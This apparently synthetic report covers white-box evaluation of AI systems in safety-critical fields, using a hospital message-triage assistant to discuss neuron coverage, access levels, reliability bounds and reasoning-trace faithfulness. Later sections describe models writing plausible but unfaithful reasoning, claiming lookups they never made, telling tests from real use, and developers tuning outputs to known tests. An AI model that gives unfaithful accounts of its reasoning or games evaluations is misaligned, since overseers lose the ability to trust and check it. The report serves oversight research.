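# White-box evaluation of AI systems in safety-critical industries

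## Inside and outside views of an AI system

White-box evaluation means examining how an AI system reaches its outputs as well as whether the outputs are right. In black-box evaluation, a tester gives the system inputs and judges only the outputs. Software engineers used these terms for programs made of readable code. Hospitals, aircraft makers, car manufacturers and banks now want to use systems that learn their behaviour from data, and people have come to use the same terms for these systems. Much of the confusion about what white-box evaluation can offer comes from this change in use.

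An industry is safety-critical when a failure of its systems can kill people or destroy things of great value; NASA's software engineering handbook lists lives, missions and assets. It is regulated when someone outside the company can block a system from being used. The two usually go together. In civil aviation, a safety assessment grades each piece of software from level A (failure would be catastrophic) to level E (failure would not affect safety), and the grade determines how much evidence the developer must provide (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022, *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*). European law requires an outside assessment of high-risk medical devices, and assessors often examine algorithms, training data and validation protocols, according to *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell,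 2025). Banking is regulated but not safety-critical in quite this sense, since supervisors take an interest in lending decisions even though a wrong one does not physically injure anyone.

### The system under test

What a hospital buys, or a regulator approves, is almost never a model on its own. In Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from the country's AI safety institute, the model is the engine and the system is the whole product around it: retrieval that fetches documents, filters on what goes in and out, tools, sometimes several agents working together. *AgentTrace* (2026), a paper on working out which model sits behind an agent, has a compact formal version:

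$$\mathcal{A} = \langle M^*, \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{O} \rangle$$

Here $M^*$ is the underlying model, $\mathcal{P}$ its standing instructions, $\mathcal{T}$ the external tools, and $\mathcal{O}$ the orchestration (the parsers, format checks and retry rules that connect the other components).

In one example, a hospital's patients write to their clinicians through a web portal. An AI assistant reads each message, retrieves passages from the hospital's clinical guidelines, writes a paragraph or two of reasoning about the case, and labels the message urgent, soon or routine. The labels set the order of a nurse's inbox, and she can overrule any of them. In the formula, $M^*$ is a language model that the hospital licenses from a developer, $\mathcal{T}$ is the guideline search, and $\mathcal{O}$ includes the code that extracts the label from the model's text.

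That code shows why the model alone is the wrong thing to test. Suppose the model writes "urgent (same day)", but the parser accepts only the bare word "urgent" and treats anything else it cannot read as "routine". The patient then waits even though the model classified the case correctly. Singapore AISI notes that a model with a strong score on public benchmarks may still fail once a developer has embedded it among domain data, guardrails and retrieval. Aviation regulators apply similar reasoning even to hardware. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the European agency, EASA, expects a new impact analysis whenever the platform that runs a trained network changes, and that the earlier certification does not automatically carry over.

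The formula leaves out the nurse, who is also part of the system. She can overrule the assistant's labels, but she may be slow to catch the most serious errors. If the assistant marks a harmless question urgent, she opens it at once and corrects the label. But if it marks a possible blood clot routine, the message goes to the bottom of the inbox, and she may not see it until the next day.

The assistant is invented, but similar tools exist. TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster* describes a tool with which the Southern California Permanente Medical Group flagged high-priority messages at 81% accuracy, and clinicians replied nearly 17 hours sooner. The improvement in reply time can't be computed from the classifier's accuracy, because it also depends on the inbox and the staff. In *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026)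 built a benchmark for sorting portal messages by medical urgency. The 8-billion-parameter models they trained for the task beat off-the-shelf models of the same size by 15 and 16 points.

There is also some evidence for the nurse's role. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) found that the best language model was Claude Haiku 4.5 with twelve worked examples in its prompt. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.475, against 0.378 for the best conventionally trained classifier, though the confidence intervals overlapped. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score with a maximum of 1, and macro-F1 averages it over the categories.) Haiku is a small model, so a higher score is probably possible. The more telling result is that when two models agreed on a label, it was reliable for self-care but not for urgent review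 by a clinician. Zhou and Li conclude that such models can help set priorities and select messages for human review, but should not run on their own.

### From code coverage to neuron coverage

In ordinary software testing, the inside of the box is source code. A tester who has the code can find out which parts of it the tests never ran. The aviation standard DO-178B (now DO-178C) requires this check for more critical software. Developers first write tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests ran, which is called structural coverage. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains that tests written from requirements can show that a program does what it should, but not that it does nothing else, because code that meets no requirement has no test. Measuring structural coverage reveals that code.

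Levels A to C require tests that run every statement at least once. Levels A and B also require tests that make every decision in the code come out both true and false. Only Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which tests show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

Suppose the hospital replaced its assistant with a hand-written rule that flagged a message if the patient reported chest pain *or* shortness of breath. Two tests, one with chest pain alone and one with neither symptom, produce both outcomes, so decision coverage is complete. But both tests would still pass if a programmer had left shortness of breath out of the rule. MC/DC requires a third test, with shortness of breath alone, which catches the omission. A decision with $n$ conditions needs at least $n + 1$ tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination takes $2^n$.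 With ten conditions, MC/DC needs at least 11 tests and testing every combination takes 1,024.

(Oddly enough, Hayhurst and colleagues avoid the phrase "white-box testing". They point out that DO-178B never uses it, and worry that it hides the link between tests and requirements. Coverage, for them, is a measure of testing and not a way of testing.)

If a neural network replaces the rule, a tester can still measure code coverage, but the code is a short run of arithmetic that proceeds in much the same way for every input. The network's response to chest pain depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an earlier finding that one randomly picked input covered 100% of the code. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case gives full coverage. A developer can therefore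 meet the coverage objective while learning almost nothing about how the network behaves. Aviation also relies on traceability, which fails too because nobody can identify the weights that implement "chest pain is urgent".

Dmitriev and colleagues avoid this problem by staying at level D, where the objectives that cause it do not apply. Collins Aerospace did something similar with a small network that suggests cruising altitudes to a pilot, who can ignore them. This is a sensible way to gain experience, but it leaves open what should replace coverage in more critical systems.

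The obvious candidate is to count neurons where one used to count lines of code. In the classic version, which goes back to a 2017 system called DeepXplore, a neuron is covered if at least one test pushes its activation (its numerical output) over a chosen threshold $t$. For a test suite $D$ and a network of $n$ neurons with activations $a_k(x)$,

$$\text{coverage}(D) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{k : \max_{x \in D} a_k(x) \geq t\}.$$

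*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) found that several such coverage criteria were poor indicators of how many faults a test set exposed. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) examined coverage in transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Coverage tracked the diversity of a test set fairly well, behaving as expected in 26 of 33 configurations on one measure of diversity and in 30 on another. But it was almost no use for revealing errors. Inputs that make the model fail raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with noise added, which suggests that coverage mostly reflects whether an input is new.

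Covering every part of a network is easy but proves little. An evaluator has to find out what the parts are doing, and how far that is possible depends on what the developer lets the evaluator access.

### Levels of access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) defined the terms that most later work on the subject uses. They think queries alone are not enough for a serious audit, but their definitions are useful whether or not one agrees.

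| Access | What the evaluator gets | On the hospital assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Freedom to design inputs, send them and analyse the outputs | Send test messages and compare the labels with those of experienced nurses |
| Grey-box | Limited internal information, such as input embeddings (the numerical form of the text), some activations or sampling probabilities | See how much probability the model gave to "urgent" when it answered "routine" |
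| De facto white-box | Freedom to run any procedure on the model through an interface, without the ability to copy its parameters | Compute on the developer's servers which words in a message most affect the label |
| White-box | Full access to weights, activations and gradients, with the ability to fine-tune | Do the same on the evaluator's own machines, or retrain the model to see what it can be made to do |
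| Outside-the-box | Facts about development and use: training data, code, documentation, deployment details, internal test results | Check who labelled the training messages and which edition of the guidelines the search draws on |

Gradients, in the fourth row, measure how the output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly. An evaluator can use them to search directly for damaging inputs, whereas a black-box tester has to guess.

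De facto white-box access is nearly as good as full white-box access. Casper and colleagues list the same attacks, interpretability methods and fine-tuning for both, and the only technique they reserve for full access is copying the parameters. They add that nobody yet knows quite how to design an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure. Outside-the-box access is independent of these levels, since an evaluator can have full documentation without access to the model, or the reverse.

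Access also varies by component. The hospital probably has only black-box access to the licensed model, perhaps with output probabilities. But it wrote the instructions, runs the guideline search, and can inspect the parser line by line. An outside tester who sees only the finished assistant has much less access, since black-box access does not reveal what subsystems there are. The tester may not be able to tell whether an input filter blocked a message or the model refused it.

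The labels vary slightly between papers, even when Casper is an author of both. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) places fine-tuning on custom data under grey-box access, while the 2024 scheme includes it only from de facto white-box access upwards. The 2026 paper also counts the system's instructions and tools as information about the model, separate from access to it. Readers who see "grey-box" in an audit report should probably ask for a list of what the auditors could do.

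### Reading a trace and opening a model

The paragraph that the assistant writes before it settles on a label is harder to place. Together with its plans and its calls to the guideline search, this paragraph forms a reasoning trace, the intermediate material that a system produces on the way to its final output. It looks like a view of the inside. Technically, though, it is output. The model generates the reasoning word by word just as it generates the label, and reading it takes no access to weights. Charnock and colleagues accordingly list raw chain-of-thought, the unedited reasoning text, under black-box access. (An evaluator may still not get to see it. *AgentTrace* assumes that the developer hides the chain-of-thought and works only from the tool calls and error statuses, which remain visible from outside.)

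People who build agents tend to use "white box" and similar terms for access to a record of the system's steps, whereas Tlaie and Farrell use "white-box" for access to neuron activations and attention heads. *How do I evaluate agentic workflows?*, on hamel.dev, advises treating the agent as a black box when checking whether it met the user's goal, then reading the logged traces step by step to find out why it failed. Label Studio, a vendor of data-labelling software, calls tracing a system's execution "glass box" evaluation, and ifnodoraemon's *Agent Observability & Debugging* describes the move to such tracing as a path from black box to white box.

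Both usages make sense because each group has a different box in mind. Practitioners mean the system, which contains traces, retrieved guidelines and filter decisions, while researchers mean the model, which contains only numbers. A vendor that has read ten thousand logs can therefore honestly tell a hospital that it has done white-box evaluation, and the hospital's reviewers may wrongly assume that somebody has examined the network. The logs' value as evidence depends on their faithfulness, the degree to which a trace reflects what determined the output. For example, a trace may discuss a patient's swollen calf sensibly even if the swelling had no effect on the label.

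The rest of this report uses "white-box evaluation" in the broad industry sense, to mean any evaluation that examines how a system reaches its outputs, whether through model internals, traces or component logs. "White-box access" keeps the narrow sense given in the table. Because the broad term covers methods that need different kinds of access, the report states what each method requires. For example, reading the assistant's trace requires a log file, while training a probe requires the model's activations, since a probe is a small classifier that tests whether those activations carry some piece of information.

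## What output tests leave unproved

Suppose the hospital runs its assistant on 30,000 old messages and finds no dangerous mistake. The argument for looking inside anyway is that those messages are a small sample of what patients might write, and a system that sorts messages for a bad reason can pass the same tests as one that sorts them for a good reason. The two may start to give different answers when something at the hospital changes, and an inspection can sometimes tell them apart before that happens.

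The point about sampling is mostly arithmetic that safety engineers worked out decades ago. The claim about inspection is much less certain, because people seldom know how often their inspections are right.

### How much a clean run proves

Let $p$ be the probability that the system fails on a randomly chosen case. If the cases are independent, it passes $n$ of them in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

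$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A clean run of 30,000 messages therefore gives a bound of about 1 in 10,000. Higher confidence takes more cases. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, give the example of 4,602 clean cases, which support a bound of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence. At 95% about 3,000 would do. A single failure in the run raises the 95% bound to about $4.7/n$, and a second raises it to about $6.3/n$. (A clean run is a generous assumption anyway, given how the triage models in Zhou and Li's comparison scored.)

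The bound also covers all messages together, while the nurse mostly worries about the urgent ones. If 2% of messages are urgent, the 30,000 include only 600 of them, and no misses among those 600 shows only that the assistant misses fewer than about 1 urgent message in 200. To show that it misses fewer than 1 in 10,000, the hospital would need 1.5 million messages.

Aviation regulators want less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 340 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated that if a system fails once in a billion ten-hour flights, a tester running 10,000 copies would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

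Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, conclude that somebody with no prior opinion of a system that has run for $t_0$ hours without a failure should give it a probability of $t_0/(t_0+t)$ of surviving a further $t$ hours. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of surviving another 9,000 is 10%. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, use the even-odds version of this rule, so they put the test for one failure in a billion hours at 115,000 years rather than 340,000.

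Two good objections are that most systems don't have to be that reliable and that computers have made testing faster. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that can run fast in the laboratory. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, their expected test time falls from over a million years to 1.32 years. Message triage has some of this advantage, since a language model can label in an afternoon the messages a hospital receives in months.

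But somebody still has to know the right answers. If a nurse needs two minutes to decide how urgent a message is, 30,000 messages take her 1,000 hours. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier paper and agreed that fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but they thought the doubt had moved to whether the test equipment and the "oracle" (whatever decides if an output is correct) could be trusted. Driving has the same problem. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) report that Waymo had by then driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. Showing at 95% confidence that a car causes at most one death per billion miles takes 3 billion miles without a death. The road miles fall far short, and the simulated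 miles would be more than enough if they were as good as real miles as evidence of safety.

Even real use doesn't always show whether an output was correct. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a monitor that can make a car brake. If the car brakes and nothing bad happens, braking may still have been unnecessary, so an analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. Similarly, if the assistant marks a message urgent and the patient recovers after the nurse acts on it, nobody finds out whether a day's delay would have mattered.

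Fixing each fault that tests reveal brings quickly diminishing returns, as Littlewood and Strigini show with data from a command and control system. By the system's 40th failure, the testers had run it for 22 times its estimated mean time to the next failure. By the 130th, the ratio was 70. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the remaining faults take longer to find, and fixing each one improves reliability less. A repair can also introduce a new fault. The usual repair for a neural network is to train it on the examples that went wrong, and Casper and colleagues warn that this can leave the underlying problem in place.

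The first step of the argument is therefore very strong for an autopilot and fairly weak for a system that is allowed to fail once in 1,000 cases. A few thousand tests can support the claim that a system stays within that limit, as long as the test cases resemble those it will handle in use. Most of the remaining argument concerns whether they do.

### Two systems with the same score

Imagine that the hospital's receptionists used to read incoming messages, and typed a callback number at the top of any that looked serious. The hospital then fine-tuned an assistant on the archive. One possible assistant has learned to recognise symptoms. Another has learned that a phone number at the top means "urgent". On old messages the two would get nearly the same score, and a larger sample from the same archive would not separate them. (This shortcut is invented; the section on knowledge dependencies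 describes real ones.)

Casper and colleagues list several ways black-box results can mislead like this. The results depend on which inputs the evaluator thought to try. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its internal reasoning is still biased. A developer who knows what the tests contain can adjust the outputs on those cases without fixing the flaw. Testing data may even reinforce a bias in the training data, as it would at the hospital, where both come from the same archive. Asking the system why it gave an answer is of limited help, since black-box explanation methods often fail to identify which inputs caused the output.

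Casper and colleagues survey other people's findings and argue for more access, so their account is not a neutral measurement of how often black-box tests go wrong. They do quote an opposing view from Google, which claimed in 2021, while lobbying on the draft of the EU's AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It is partly right about source code, as the failure of code coverage on neural networks suggests, but that does not mean weights and activations are equally uninformative.

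A tester can find any difference between the two assistants that affects patients without inspecting either one, because the assistants must give different labels to some input. In this case the test is easy, since the tester can delete the phone numbers and run the messages again. But somebody has to think of phone numbers first, and the assistant might have picked up thousands of other features, such as the length of a message, the hour at which the patient sent it or the name of a particular clinic. If an inspection suggests that the assistant is using the first line of the message, the tester knows which experiment to run.

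Google's claim does not address the sensible comparison, which is between spending the whole budget on output tests and spending part of it on finding out which output tests to run.

### When conditions change

The phone-number assistant does no harm as long as the receptionists keep typing patients' numbers into the messages. Then the hospital redesigns its portal so that patients enter their own numbers in a separate box, and the receptionists stop typing them. Messages about chest pain now arrive without a number, and the assistant marks them routine, even though nobody has changed the model.

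Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a program's reliability means its reliability in a particular environment. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict how reliable it would be in another. Designers of bridges and engines can often test them under more stress than they will meet in use, and then expect them to cope with normal stress. Software has no obvious equivalent of a heavier load, because specific combinations of events cause its failures. Language models can sometimes distinguish a test from real use, in which case the test is itself a different environment.

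The hospital should test the assistant again whenever something changes, but it would probably not think of a new box on a web form as a medical change. It can also restrict the assistant to its operational design domain, the conditions under which it is meant to work, although a description of those conditions is unlikely to mention how receptionists type.

A shortcut can also be harmless. If the feature the assistant relies on will always accompany urgency, the assistant will keep giving good answers for a bad reason, and an inspector who raises the alarm will have cost the hospital money for nothing. Whether a shortcut is dangerous depends on what might change, and the hospital's staff usually know more about that than the inspector does.

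Zhao and colleagues developed a statistical method for carrying evidence from one set of conditions to another. It requires some prior belief about how the failure rates before and after the change are related. For example, an assessor may have grounds to think that a self-driving car is moving to easier roads. For a neural network, it is hard to see how an assessor could justify such a belief without some idea of the mechanism.

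### What a clean inspection is worth

Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee that a black-box system is free of a particular fault. Casper and colleagues think that inspecting a model's internals can supply a different kind of evidence. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users' opinions. A tester can send messages from conservative and liberal users and compare the replies. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal representations which kind of user it had, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not adapt its answers to the user's politics, because it would cover conversations that nobody had tried.

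However, one classifier's failure to tell doesn't show that no classifier could, and Casper and colleagues admit that the methods are imperfect. Bloomfield and Rushby are more pessimistic. Traditional assurance of critical systems requires a near-complete understanding of the design, which they consider infeasible for machine learning at present.

An inspection can be useful well short of that. How useful it is can be worked out with Bayes' theorem, using made-up numbers. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 30% chance that its assistant relies on a shortcut that the tests cannot expose. An inspector has a method with 80% sensitivity (it flags 80% of systems that have such a shortcut) and 90% specificity (it clears 90% of those that don't). In 1,000 such cases, one would expect:

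| | Inspector flags it | Inspector clears it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| No shortcut | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Total | 310 | 690 | 1,000 |

If $S$ means that there is a shortcut, then

$$P(S \mid \text{clear}) = \frac{60}{690} \approx 9\%, \qquad P(S \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{240}{310} \approx 77\%.$$

More tests on old messages would leave the probability at 30%, whether they used 30,000 messages or 30 million, because both kinds of assistant pass those tests equally often. This is the best case for inspection, because a fairly crude look inside can provide evidence that no amount of the same testing can.

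The difference could affect a hospital's decision to buy the assistant. Suppose an assistant with the shortcut would miss one urgent message in ten after the portal changes. The expected share of urgent messages missed because of the shortcut is then 3% before the inspection, 0.9% after a clean result and 7.7% after a flag. A hospital might reasonably buy the assistant at 0.9%, with a nurse checking the routine pile, and refuse at 7.7%.

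These results depend on the assumed 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and the true values are seldom known. If the sensitivity is actually 40%, a clean result leaves the probability of a shortcut at 22%, so the hospital has learned little from the inspection. If the specificity is 60%, a flag raises the probability only to 46%, and the hospital should probably run more tests rather than reject the system. Measuring sensitivity requires many systems that are known to have shortcuts. Researchers can plant shortcuts deliberately, as in the experiments covered in the section on probes and interventions, but a planted shortcut may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

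Missing error rates are an old problem in safety engineering. In their 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini complained that formal verification tools had improved a lot, but nobody was recording how often "proved" properties later turned out to be false.

If two inspections made independent mistakes, two clean results would lower the 9% to 2%, but the hospital can't assume they do. If both methods miss the same shortcuts and clear the same systems, the second result adds nothing. Butler and Finelli discuss an experiment that tested a similar assumption. Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of the same program written and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two inspectors who use similar tools on the same model could easily miss the same problems.

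### Conservative Bayesian inference

The 30% prior is no better founded than the error rates. An ordinary Bayesian calculation about failure rates is even more demanding, because it needs a probability distribution over all possible rates. Most experts can't supply one. They can choose a convenient curve, but when tests find few failures or none, the result may depend more on the curve than on the evidence.

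In conservative Bayesian inference, the expert states only what they can defend, for example "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000". Infinitely many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method reports the most pessimistic answer that any of them gives to the question at hand.

Bishop and colleagues work out the simplest version, in which there is no test evidence yet. If an expert has a doubt $x$ that the failure probability is below $y$, the worst case is that the system fails with probability $y$ if the expert is right and fails every time if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure on the next case is then at most

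$$x + y - xy.$$

People have reasoned that 99% confidence in a failure probability below 1 in 100,000 makes it safe to claim a probability of 1 in 1,000. The formula gives about 1 in 100, nearly all of it from the 1% of doubt. To claim 1 in 1,000 this way, the expert must be more than 99.9% confident. By this standard, an inspection that leaves a 9% doubt is far from enough on its own. The standard may be too strict for the hospital's assistant, which would still get many messages right even if it used a shortcut, but the hospital would need an argument for using a more lenient number.

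Test evidence makes the method less severe. Suppose the assessor has confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$, and wants to claim that it is at most a larger value $p$. Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst distribution has just two points. When $n$ tests produce no failures, it puts probability $\theta$ at exactly $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above $p$, so the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least

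$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 1 in 100,000 and $p$ is 1 in 10,000, an assessor who starts out 70% confident needs about 23,300 clean cases to reach 95%, and one who starts out 90% confident needs about 8,300. The rule of $3/n$ requires 30,000. Zhao and colleagues stress that the two kinds of "95% confidence" have different meanings, though people use both for the same decisions. Inspection could therefore reduce the testing needed if it gives the assessor good grounds for a higher starting confidence $\theta$. But this works only for faults that the tests could expose. The formula assumes that a bad system fails the tests more often than a good one, which is not true of the phone-number assistant on old messages.

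Zhao and colleagues show that naive attempts to be conservative may produce over-optimistic claims, because what counts as pessimistic depends on the quantity being bounded. Salako and Muhammad find that even cautious assessors may reach dangerously optimistic conclusions when failure records do not separate false alarms from missed dangers. A hospital log with only the entry "nurse changed the label" has this defect, because the entry would be the same for a rash marked urgent and a blood clot marked routine.

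The licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain in the early 1990s shows how people handled these difficulties in practice. According to Bishop and colleagues, the software that would shut the reactor down was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Experts reviewed the development process, the test results and an analysis of the code, but could not agree that this evidence was enough to support the figure. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be acceptable, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. The regulators accepted this less demanding figure on largely qualitative evidence. Statistical testing supported it with high confidence only after they had licensed the reactor.

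Bloomfield and Rushby similarly recommend putting less trust in an AI system's learned component and surrounding it with simpler guards that engineers can verify in the usual way. The hospital could add a rule that moves any message containing "chest pain" to the top of the inbox, regardless of the model's output. They acknowledge that this gets difficult when the guard itself has to perceive the world. A patient may describe a heart attack as bad indigestion, and a guard that can recognise it would probably have to be another language model, for which the hospital would need the same evidence.

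## Whether reasoning traces can be trusted

The easiest way to look inside the hospital's assistant is to read what it writes before it gives a label. This text explains the label only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the assistant chose the label. In most of the tests on medical questions described below, the written reasoning influenced the answer less than a reader would assume. However, the tests have weaknesses, and some of the most striking numbers probably exaggerate the problem.

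Suppose a patient writes that her left calf has been swollen and sore since a long flight. The trace might contain the following:

| Part of the trace | Example | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | "Check the guideline on leg swelling, then decide" | Claim by the model |
| Tool call | Search for "one-sided leg swelling" at 09:14 | Record of an event |
| Retrieved text | The guideline passage that the search returned | Record of an event |
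| Written reasoning | "Swelling in one calf after a long flight suggests a clot" | Claim by the model |
| Final answer | "Urgent" | The output itself |

The hospital's code logs the tool calls and the retrieved text, so any search in the log did take place. The model writes the plan and the reasoning, and it can write "the guideline recommends same-day assessment" without having looked anything up. A reviewer can catch this by comparing the claim with the log, without knowing how the model works. The log can't show whether the retrieved passage affected the label. The section on knowledge dependencies explains how to find that out.

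The hospital may also be reading a summary, because some developers release a processed version of the reasoning instead of the original. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that a summary may leave out hesitation and self-correction, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. They did not test this, but a nurse who wants to know how sure the model was would need those parts.

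### Plausible, valid, faithful and useful

Suppose a receptionist has typed a callback number at the top of the message about the calf, and the assistant has learned the phone-number shortcut described in the previous section. The assistant writes that the message is urgent because swelling in one calf after a long flight suggests a clot, and the guideline calls for same-day assessment of suspected clots.

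A nurse would find this trace plausible, and it is logically valid because its conclusion follows from the facts and the guideline. Then a tester deletes the phone number and reruns the message. This time the assistant writes that a sore calf after hours in a cramped seat is usually a muscle strain, and marks the message routine. The original trace was not faithful, because it gave the calf as the reason for the label when the phone number had determined it.

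Whether the trace is useful for monitoring depends on what the monitor (a person or a second model that reads traces) is looking for. A reviewer can learn from the trace that the assistant registered the swelling, but not that it relies on phone numbers. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a specified property of the system's behaviour. Li and colleagues require the monitor to beat a simple baseline on cases it has not seen before. They argue that evidence of faithfulness does not establish monitorability, or the reverse, so a vendor who claims both should have tested both.

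Plausibility is the easiest of the four to achieve and the least informative. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate the answers of three commercial models to 30 medical questions from an online forum. The physicians rated some models clearly above others, while the laypeople rated all three about equally well. For one model, laypeople found answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete.

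### Grading the steps

Experts can check whether reasoning is valid by grading it one step at a time. Medical calculations are a good place to start because each step has a right answer. MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark built on 55 widely used clinical calculators, originally accepted any final number within 5% of the correct one. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, replaced this with four checks: whether the model chose the right formula ($F$), extracted the right values from the patient's notes ($E$), calculated correctly ($C$) and gave the right final answer ($A$). A case passes only if every check does:

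$$\text{pass} = F \wedge E \wedge C \wedge A.$$

The grader also records the earliest step that failed, because its error carries into later steps. If the model uses yesterday's blood result instead of today's, correct arithmetic will not fix the answer.

Under this scoring, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. The drop cannot all be attributed to right answers reached by wrong steps, because Wang and colleagues also made the numerical tolerance much stricter. But they do describe a case where the model reached the correct value after inventing several things.

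Suppose a guideline gives points for risk factors and treats three or more points as urgent, but the assistant always leaves out the point for recent surgery. A patient who should get five points gets four and is still correctly labeled urgent. The next patient should get three points but gets two, and so waits until tomorrow. Checking only the first patient's label would not reveal the fault, but someone who reads the steps can find it before the second patient writes in.

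Triage usually involves more judgement than this, and graders disagree about judgement. To measure how much, one has to allow for agreement by luck. If two graders each pass 90% of the steps at random, they will agree on 82% of them ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. For these two graders, 91% agreement sounds excellent but gives a kappa of only 0.5.

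*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compared individual physicians' judgements of a model's responses with a reference based on their colleagues' judgements. The average kappa across physicians was 0.81, which indicates good agreement. Agreement was highest on clinical calculation and lowest on whether the model had properly applied the evidence, where individual physicians' kappa ranged from 0.48 to 0.69. Unfortunately, a hospital that grades triage reasoning mostly cares about how the model applies evidence.

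Physicians also disagree when no model is involved. For *ER-Reason* (2025), a benchmark built from emergency-room notes, physicians worked through cases and used a five-point scale to score how much each new finding raised or lowered the likelihood of a diagnosis. They gave the same score only 52.6% of the time. Their scores on the final diagnosis still had a rank correlation of 0.77, so they mostly agreed on the direction of the change but disagreed on its size.

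Step grading is therefore much better at finding definite errors, such as a missed symptom or a misquoted guideline, than at producing a precise score. If a vendor reports that physicians approved 93% of its system's reasoning steps and 90% of a competitor's, the hospital should ask how often the physicians agreed with each other. It should probably also use yes-or-no questions where it can. Automated graders make larger samples practical, but they make errors of their own, which the section on testing platforms covers.

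However, grading would not expose the phone number, because any physician would give the trace about the swollen calf full marks. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of existing grading schemes, calls faithfulness their clearest gap. Scores for correctness or completeness don't measure faithfulness, because a model's stated reasoning can be correct and complete without having caused the answer.

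### Planting a hint

Faithfulness tests change something and run the system again. They need only black-box access if the tester can see the trace. They also avoid much of the expert review that limits output testing, because the tester compares two labels and no nurse has to decide which is right.

In a hint test, a tester takes messages that the assistant labels "urgent" or "soon" and adds a sentence such as "My neighbour is a nurse and says this can wait." The tester reruns the messages and, among those now labelled "routine", counts how many traces mention the neighbour.

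Some of these messages would have switched anyway, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. The tester can estimate how many by rerunning the original messages without the added sentence. Let $h$ be the share that switch to routine with the hint, $c$ the share that switch without it, and $m$ the share of switched traces that mention the hint. About $1 - c/h$ of the switches are then due to the hint, and

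$$\text{hint score} = \min\left(\frac{m}{1 - c/h},\ 1\right).$$

Suppose 200 of 1,000 messages switch with the hint, 40 switch without it, and 60 of the 200 traces mention the neighbour. The raw share is 30%. Only 160 of the 200 switches (80%) are due to the hint, so the corrected score is 60/160, or 37.5%. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) makes a correction of this kind when it scores monitors. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that a score that ignores answers that would have occurred without the hint can rise even if monitors have not become better at detecting the hint's influence.

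Even a corrected score needs some interpretation. A trace may mention the neighbour's opinion and dismiss it, although the label follows that opinion. This counts as a mention, but it is hardly an honest account. It also isn't always wrong for the assistant to follow the hint, since a neighbour who is a nurse may be right.

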